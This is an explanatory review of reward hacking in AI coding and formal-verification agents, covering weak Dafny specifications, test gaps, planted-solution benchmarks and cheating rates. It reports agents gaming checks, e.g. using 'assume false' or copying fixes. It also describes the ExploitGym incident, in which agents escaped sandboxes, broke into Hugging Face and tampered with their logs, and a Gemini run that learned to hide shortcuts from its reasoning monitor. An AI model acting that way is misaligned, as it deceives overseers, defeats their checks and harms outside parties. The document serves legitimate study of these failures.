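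A test can confirm that the routine returns 55 when n is 10, but Dafny has to establish the postcondition for every n. For this, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a fact that holds before and after each pass through the loop. Here the invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. It holds at the start, when both sides are 0. If it holds before a pass, the pass raises i to i + 1 and s to i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the invariant holds afterwards. The loop ends when i equals n, and the invariant then gives the postcondition. Dafny turns each of these steps into a logical condition, called a proof obligation, and accepts the program once an automatic solver has proved them all.

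A model can try to avoid the work of proving a program correct by weakening the postcondition, adding a precondition that excludes difficult inputs, or writing "assume false", from which anything follows. Developers can block these tricks by comparing the model's specification with the original and banning commands like "assume false", but any errors in the original specification remain.

Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), distinguishes the specification given to the verifier from the one intended. If Dafny accepts a program, the program satisfies the given specification, but it is sure to satisfy the intended one only if the given specification demands at least as much. As with formal theorems, even a verifier without bugs can therefore accept many programs that violate the intended specification.

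### Training on Dafny's verdict

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny and held out another 265. Each problem had an English description, a fixed specification and an empty routine to fill in. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned 0 if it did neither, changed the specification or used a banned command.

The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a best of 0.581. The thesis reports this as a rise from 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures are not quite pass rates, because they include partial credit. At a reward of 0.581, between 53% and 58% of the programs passed verification. By the end of the run, the reward on the training problems had risen to 0.752, while the held-out reward had fallen to 0.539.

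Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out problems at successive points in training. The answers had become short and repetitive, and they exploited the tasks in several ways.

In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model's program returned 0 for every input, so Dafny correctly accepted it, but the program does not solve the problem.

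Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function that computes a × b − a − b + 1, and required the program's result to equal the helper's value. The model's program called the helper. Tan counts this as exploitation because the model did not have to work out an algorithm. But for someone who only wants the program, this case is quite different from Cowbell Packing, because the program is correct if the helper's formula is correct.

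The partial credit had an effect too. The model moved towards standard templates that compile, which earned 0.1 even when the proof failed.

The held-out score did not reveal any of this because the held-out problems came from the same source and had the same weaknesses. Five problems are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from exploits, but Tan's next step gives a rough idea of how common the weaknesses were. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task on how faithful its specification was to the description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult it was. Of the 677 tasks from the original source, 196 passed the filter. Some of the other 481 were merely too easy, so not all of them had faulty specifications.

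### A more faithful reward can be harder to learn from

Tan added tasks from other sources that passed the same filter and trained again on the full set of 1,149. The held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The training reward fell as well, so the model had not just memorised its training tasks. In a third experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters got up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure.

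| Run | Model size | Held-out measure | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7 billion | Average reward, one attempt | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks | 7 billion | Average reward, one attempt | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks with error messages | 30 billion | Share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The filtered tasks were harder and used a different answer format, and the third run also changed the model, the reward and the number of attempts. Tan therefore warns against attributing the rise from 9.7% to 31.1% to the error messages. The model also seldom made good use of them. In a sample of 320 held-out episodes, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of those verified on the first attempt.

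The filtered reward was closer to what Tan wanted, but it was also sparser. Group-based scoring needs a mix of passes and failures. If each of K outputs passes independently with probability p, the chance of getting one is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

With eight outputs, this is 99% when p is one half, but only 8% when p is 1 in 100. Weak specifications raise p, so a model trained on them makes quick progress. Removing weak specifications leaves more tasks that the model almost always fails, and from which it learns almost nothing. So developers who look only at the reward curve have a reason to prefer the weaker specifications.

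A reward can be strict and still give a model plenty to learn from. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave failed programs credit for the share of proof obligations they met, out of a list fixed before the model started. A separate audit could overrule the verifier. Before small deductions for things like wasted turns, the scores fell into these ranges:

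| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified only by altering the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model's verification rate on held-out Dafny programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The rate reached 71.0% with a pass/fail reward under otherwise identical settings.

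Those percentages still measure success against the given specifications. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues also checked the model's work with an independent test. The model had to fix a problem in a real Python project, and also write a separate program that captured the required behaviour and prove it correct. At best, 88.1% of the held-out episodes produced a fully verified program, while 72.5% produced a fix that passed the project's withheld tests. The verifier never examined the fix, so some of the difference may come from fixes that don't match the verified program, and some from specifications that miss part of what the tests require.

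### Verified programs with little to prove

Weak specifications also distort measurements when no model is being trained. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made 1,640 attempts at 164 short programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. But only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny still proves that a program without a postcondition finishes and never reads past the end of a list, but not that its answer is right.

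The model was following its instructions. The worked example in the system's prompt has no postcondition and puts the expected answers in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues caution against reading 1.9% as the share of meaningful proofs. A postcondition can state the whole requirement without naming anything in the separate specification, and one that does name something there can be trivially true. A program with an empty proof may still work, since 77.4% of the attempts passed an extended set of tests. The 99.1% figure is misleading only if read as the share of programs that work.

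Their example of finding the largest number in a list shows how a postcondition can refer to the specification and still be too weak. Suppose the specification defines a condition, MaxCorrect, that only requires the result to be at least 0. Given the list [5, 3, 7], a program that returns 0 satisfies this condition, and Dafny accepts it. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number in the list would rule out 0 but allow 1,000. Also requiring the result to be in the list would leave 7 as the only answer.

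Vempaty and colleagues' own system is stricter and rejects any component whose postconditions never refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the software that runs the tests, or in the tests themselves could also account for some failures.

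Programs that pass can have poor specifications too. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 of them also passed a set of checks that included running the postcondition on outputs known to be right or wrong. Some of the other programs' specifications might have accepted wrong answers.

### How often specifications are wrong

Tan's tasks came from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). "Vericoding" is the researchers' word for having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

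These figures cover only tasks that a model had solved, and weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so the figures may overstate the problem in the whole collection. For training, however, the solved tasks are the ones that matter, because the model gets its reward from them. Bursuc and colleagues deliberately kept faulty specifications in the collection because repairing them is part of real verification work. They also expect models to use any solution that a specification leaks, and hold the person who wrote the specification responsible.

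Specifications written by people can be worse. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean programming tasks with human-written reference specifications. The audit found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The English descriptions of another 13 tasks had more than one reasonable reading, so they left the intended specification unclear.

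The audit also shows that AI agents can find many of these faults before anyone trains on them. But models make similar mistakes when they write specifications themselves. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that ruled out only pairs in which both numbers are even, so it would accept 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

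*SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, describes how a specification that verifies but guarantees nothing can outscore a meaningful one whose proof fails. Its training method therefore gives trivial specifications no reward. This removes the emptiest specifications, but it doesn't exclude a condition like the one that accepts 3 and 6, which is not trivial. To catch such errors, *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competition problems, tests whether each specification rejects known wrong outputs, and at least two experts review every problem.

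### Requirements and software outside the proof

Even after careful review removes most errors of this kind, a specification can still omit whole requirements, such as limits on time and memory. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny, had a language model compare each specification with the original problem, and corrected the 14 that it flagged. Their system, AxDafny, then produced verified programs for 127 of the 200 easy and medium problems. When they ran these programs on the original tests, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory.

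None of the 127 failed because of a wrong answer, though a program that runs out of time produces no answer to check. The specifications described the right results but generally did not limit time or memory, so the system could use slow methods that were easier to prove correct. Converting the programs from Dafny to Python slowed them further.

Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into the Lean language, passed the library's test suite and proved the code correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, that theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. Showing that the output is smaller and that other programs can read it takes further theorems or tests.

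kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library, called lean-zip. A Claude agent, which did not know that the code was verified, ran it more than 105 million times on inputs designed to make it fail. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, which is a remarkable result, because errors of that kind have troubled the C version for decades. It did find two faults in parts that the proofs did not cover.

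One bug was in the ZIP-reading code, about which nobody had proved anything. This code accepts the file size stated in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes makes the program request more memory than the computer has and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Like a bug in Lean's kernel, a fault in the runtime undermines results that depend on it, however carefully people wrote the specification. The runtime reserves n + 24 bytes to store n bytes. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, then lets the program write far more. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released up to that point.

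## Coding agents graded by test suites

Few software projects have a formal specification, but most have tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected results. Tests are therefore the usual check for coding agents, language models that can read and edit files and run commands. A test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include, so it is nearly always a partial check.

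### How tests grade a repository task

To build a task, developers search public code repositories for a reported problem that someone has already fixed. They use the repository's history of changes to restore the project to its state before the fix, then give the agent a description of the problem. When the agent has finished, a program runs hidden tests on its code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of this kind, uses two lists of tests. Tests on the first list fail on the old code and should pass after a fix. Tests on the second should pass both before and after, to catch changes that break something else. Developers also train models on such tasks and reward them when the tests pass. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from a larger benchmark with the help of human reviewers.

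An agent can pass the tests without solving the problem by writing code that works only in the tested cases. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but under one setting it also rejected valid points. One agent changed the code to accept the valid points, but the change also let through points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests didn't include such a point under that setting, so the agent's code passed. This may have been an oversight, but an agent can also store the expected answers on purpose.

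An agent can also pass by finding the existing fix instead of working one out. The fix may still be in the project's history or on GitHub, which hosts many public projects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so it could have worked out many of the answers it copied, though apparently not all.

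A copied fix is usually correct code. If the desired outcome is a working program, copying achieves it, and the fix should pass the tests. But people who train a model want it to learn to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and people who evaluate one want to know whether it can. For them, accepting a copied fix is an error, and better tests would not catch it, because the code is the same whether the agent copied it or worked it out.

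### How much the tests miss

Arunkumar and colleagues report that Rajan (2026) found that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that accept at least one incorrect patch. This figure is not the share of passes that are hacks, which also depends on how often agents submit such patches.

A project called SWE-ABS comes closer to measuring that share. It produced stronger tests for the same benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 2,184 of those patches, or about 20%, failed the new tests. Some of the patches that failed may have been correct, though. The SWE-ABS researchers inspected their new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some required behaviour specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but they could have missed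 others. The share can also be much higher than the 20% average on the hardest tasks, for the reason given earlier about low solve rates.

OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit covered 138 tasks on which OpenAI's models had performed inconsistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on training environments, reports that 18.8% of the audited tasks tested for functions that the problem description did not mention. The share among all 500 tasks could be lower, because OpenAI had selected suspicious ones for the audit.

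Over-strict tests can do more harm in training than the random false rejections described earlier, which mostly slow learning. If the tests require something the task description leaves out, an agent that follows the description fails. To pass, an agent has to guess the missing requirement, remember the original fix or get hold of the tests. The essay argues that training on such tasks rewards a model for working towards the grader's criteria instead of the request, a habit that might carry over to other tasks.

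Developers can strengthen tests without making them too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models from two families to look for wrong patches among those that had passed the tests. When a model found an input that showed a patch to be wrong, the researchers turned that input into a new test. They kept the test only if the reference patch and every other patch the models had not labelled wrong passed it. This produced 493 new tests for 143 tasks. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the patches the models had labelled wrong, without seeing the models' verdicts. One considered 10 wrong and the other 12, so even careful readers can disagree about whether a patch achieves the outcome.

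Gaps are also common in tasks where an agent operates a computer by typing commands. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,860 such tasks without solving them, and did not show them the verifier's code. The models succeeded at least once on 409 tasks, or 22%. This figure measures how many tasks models can cheat on when told to, not how often they cheat on their own.

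FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, or accept it into the official version of the code. Besides passing tests, maintainers want code to be readable, fit the rest of the project and do no more than it should. The benchmark uses different tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so its scores don't show how many patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests a maintainer would reject. A judgement about merging covers more of the outcome than tests do, but is harder to turn into a reward that a model cannot influence.

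### How often agents take a shortcut

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the instructions, so that an agent's cheating can be distinguished from an honest pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 and 2 to give 5. An agent can't pass that test by following the instructions, so any agent that passes has cheated.

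*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four current models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2) on 100 samples of ImpossibleBench each. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. This shows that they follow the tests when the tests conflict with the instructions, but it doesn't show why. In ordinary work the tests are sometimes more up to date than the written description, so a model might be treating them as the better guide to what people want.

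Roth and colleagues' own benchmark measures whether agents use an answer that someone seems to have left behind by accident. They took 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic coding and command-line tasks, and added a folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests. Monitoring software records any access to these files, so nobody has to interpret a transcript to decide whether an agent cheated. Five agents attempted every task under five conditions, ranging from no warning to an instruction not to read the folder. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

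| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using a leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

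Roth and colleagues consider the second column of figures the most realistic, because developers can ask an agent not to cheat but usually don't know which gaps it will find. That general request roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate went up. In one run, Gemini's reasoning considered whether the warning covered the planted solution and concluded that using it was valid problem-solving. More specific instructions worked better, though some agents found ways around them. In one run, GLM-5.2's reasoning was that an instruction not to read the files did not prohibit running them.

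The rates measured without a warning may overstate misconduct. A note in the folder says it contains the reference solutions and tests, but doesn't tell the agent to stay out. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. But the monitoring covers only the planted files, so an agent that cheated in some other way counts as honest.

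Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, and they tended to do so early. With the general warning, half of the agents that opened the files did so in the first quarter of the run, so many of them had not spent long on an honest attempt.

A model's cheating rate depends on the benchmark. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on both benchmarks, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, none of the four cheated on more than 2% of tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, whose tasks offer shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 frontier models.

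Roth and colleagues describe capable coding models as writing contradictory answers into code by reflex. But the Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* found that, for at least one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gaming a task depends on what the model believes about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. A model that aimed only to produce working software would have little reason to respond to the grader's ability, so this is some evidence of check-passing, in which the check itself influences what the model does.

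### Searching for answers after the leaks are closed

Removing the leaked answers shows whether agents stop looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested this on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models solve only some of the time, from a private collection that has no tasks in common with the public benchmarks. Each agent worked in a container without network access. The project's history contained no later changes, and Gui had deleted any remaining traces of them. The agents could read the code but not edit it, and had to write a plan for the fix. Gui ran nine models three times on each task.

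Gui sorts the attempts by how far they depart from an engineer's normal work. The mildest is looking for later versions of the code in the project's history or online. A more serious attempt is searching the history's raw storage for changes that no longer appear in the history. The most serious is searching the rest of the disk for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the code, or probing the limits of the container. Gui treats a routine look through the full history as honest and allows a model to remember the fix from its training data.

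Nearly every model tried to recover the answer. Two MiniMax models each tried on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code made no attempts on those ten, apart from inspecting installed software for a task about a faulty build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested as a baseline, also inspected installed software for that task and made no attempts on the other 19. Gui could not test OpenAI's models because they did not work with the testing software.

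Most attempts were on the harder tasks. No model made an attempt on two tasks: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a standard label to an image format. On the others, agents typically started honestly and began searching for the answer when they got stuck. Roth and colleagues, by contrast, saw agents cheat early, perhaps because those agents had the answer in plain view while Gui's had to search for it.

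In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. It then checked whether the connection had really failed and searched the history for later changes. When none of this produced the fix, it worked one out from the code. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was stuck on a timing bug in Linux. It reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that whoever built the benchmark might have left the fix behind. It searched the history, the network and the disk before settling on its own plan.

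Closing the leaks protected the results, since an agent that can't find an answer has to derive or remember it, but the agents still tried to look. A reward based only on the final code would not discourage this, because a failed search only takes time. So even if a check accepts only correct fixes, agents can keep the habit of looking for the answer first, much as the game agent kept running past the coin despite a correct reward.

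However, the searches don't all show the same aim. The instructions Gui describes do not forbid looking for an existing fix, and an engineer who wanted a bug gone would often check whether someone had already fixed it. Looking for the hidden tests is stronger evidence that an agent is trying to pass rather than fix the bug, because the tests help it pass without giving its user anything.

Gui believes models learned the habit as a shortcut from training tasks that leaked the answer. Gui trained no models to test this, but other evidence makes it plausible. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, found that 60 of the project's environments gave the model some form of the reference solution. Even after the developers removed later changes from the history in one set of coding tasks, 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. *Reward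 Hacking Benchmark* compared two DeepSeek models that share a starting point and found far more exploits in the one with more reinforcement learning.

Seeing examples of cheating can also make agents cheat more, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that saw an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Even without an example, about a third of agents cheated after being told only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

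None of this shows how a model would behave if its training had never contained a leak. We don't know how the models Gui tested were trained, but they probably met many leaks. A model trained only in sealed environments might never learn to search, because searching would never have earned it any reward. Or it might search anyway, because it would have read many accounts of engineers looking up fixes and learned to try every tool it has when stuck. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with leaks and one without, and then give both copies Gui's test. The train puzzle experiment described earlier included such a comparison, but the researchers looked only at what the models submitted.

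### Lower rates in the newest models

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than rival models on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. TechRadar's article on the tracker, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), includes the question "The end of reward hacking?"

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests agents for cheating. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.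 The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot train on them.

Gray Swan has tested 20 models, and the seven with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows eight of the models. Its Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

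| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These good results come only months after much worse ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The same month, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment to look for answers, an incident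 the next section describes.

Gray Swan's test also provides direct evidence of what models try to do, because it leaves shortcuts open. A model that turns down an available shortcut gives better evidence that it is pursuing the outcome than a model that had none. Gui's result for Claude Opus 4.8 agrees with Gray Swan's, so training on verifiable rewards does not inevitably make models look for ways around the task. But the scores do not show what reduced this habit. The developers may have penalised cheating directly, taught the models in other ways what users want, or closed gaps in their training tasks, and only closing gaps would support the convergence claim.

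A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task containing a planted shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

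Across a larger set of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments, and in some of those runs it also misreported what its code did. For comparison, peralice took a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose grader had flaws nobody had planted, and made the target harder to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. Based on a few days of work, peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to planted shortcuts.

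## Checks on how an answer was reached

Tests can't distinguish a copied fix from one that the agent worked out, so people who care about the difference have to make the check more complete by also grading how the agent reached the fix. But the grader has only a record of this, such as a log of the agent's commands or its written reasoning, and the agent produces much of that record itself. The agent can therefore respond to the check by changing what it does or by changing what the record shows. Two cases from 2026 mainly show agents changing the record.

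### How ExploitGym grades the route

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Each target contains a flag, a secret string that the agent should be able to get only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have.

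A correct flag shows that the agent broke in, but it might have used an easier flaw nearby or copied a published attack. The benchmark therefore has a second stage, in which another AI agent reads the full record of the attempt and judges whether it used the flaw named in the task. An attempt succeeds only if it passes both stages, and the second one changes the scores a lot:

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw |
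|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its flags by some other route, which Wang and colleagues regard as a sign of skill. Whether a check should take the route into account depends on what people want to find out. Those attempts count as successes for someone who wants to know whether an agent can break into a program at all, but not for someone who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is.

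To test the judges, two of the researchers examined 59 attempts that had captured the flag, and set aside one they couldn't decide. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all the other 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and both times it disagreed, it wrongly accepted an unintended route. These are good results, but only 28 of the attempts had used an unintended route, and a judge that makes no mistakes in 28 cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 10%. As with the mathematics judges described earlier, a judge that is accurate on ordinary attempts may not be accurate on attempts designed to mislead it.

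### Agents that prepared for a check nobody ran

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure how well they could attack software. The evaluation ended in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's internal version of the grader checked only the flag.

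The agents believed that the check also covered how they obtained the flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and told that other approaches would fail. Some agents also found the ExploitGym paper online, read that a flag alone was not sufficient, and shared this on an improvised message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used.

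Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without solving it. Under OpenAI's actual grader, they could have submitted that flag and passed. Many instead kept working, some for days, to make it look as if they had earned the flag honestly. In the process, agents escaped their sandboxes, broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, and tampered with some records of their own actions. The independent investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI notes that none of this improved their scores.

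The agents mostly discussed tasks they had little hope of solving. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Some were probably impossible. The agent that started the board did so after concluding that no attack through the flaw in its target could work, because the target discarded the flawed code's output. Most messages in the first hours were about finding valid solutions, but by 10 July most were about ways to deceive the scorer.

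For an impossible task, the set G of outputs that achieve the outcome is empty, so any output that a check accepts is an accepted error. The check OpenAI ran accepted a flag that the agent hadn't earned. The more complete check that the agents imagined would have accepted the same flag with a convincing false history. Believing in that check could not bring the agents closer to the outcome on these tasks, and it led them to attempt a more elaborate deception.

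An agent pursuing the outcome would have reported that it could not do the task, and one that knew how the grader worked and cared only about its score would have submitted the flag. These agents were instead trying to pass a check they wrongly believed existed. Some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the scorer for the others, so their conduct also doesn't fit the simple view that each agent was maximising its own score.

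The agents called any agent that had seen its flag by illegitimate means "poisoned". They expected the scorer to find the first place the flag appeared in the record and fail the agent for it, possibly even if the agent later found a real attack. If a route check permanently fails an attempt for one early shortcut, the agent has nothing to gain from working honestly afterwards.

These results suggest that improving an imperfect check does not always bring behaviour closer to the outcome. They do not refute the convergence argument, which is about checks that accept no errors, because the agents thought they could fool the check they imagined.

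### How far the incident generalises

About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cybersecurity safeguards OpenAI had turned off for the evaluation. In a later test, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The scale of the incident may therefore be specific to the unreleased model and those conditions, but cheating on such tasks is not limited to them, since all five models in the UK institute's tests did it.

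OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Impossible tasks are not so rare, however. In May, one of the company's training runs unintentionally included a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it depended on linked files and the agent had no internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around the restriction.

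Earlier training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it into its submission and earned the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp. The site offered no way to set one, so the agent changed it by unauthorised means and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The model may therefore have learned the habit from gaps in earlier checks, as one would expect from the convergence argument. The incident doesn't show how a model trained only on complete checks would have acted.

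The 1,200 agents shared a model, instructions and a message board, so one mistaken belief about the grader could spread to hundreds of them, and their results are not 1,200 separate observations. A few agents read the board and refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they warn that those agents made errors, some of which the researchers may not have caught.

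### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

The ExploitGym agents only imagined a route check, and they were not being trained at the time. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

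Over the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared in its reasoning. Yet features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last two percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all the tasks, so the rise in the total has to be added in. Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts in some number of tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts. The numbers then change as follows:

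| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only 10%. The model's output may still have mentioned many shortcuts, but in fewer or vaguer words. A developer counting suspicious terms would have seen a large improvement even though the problem had grown.

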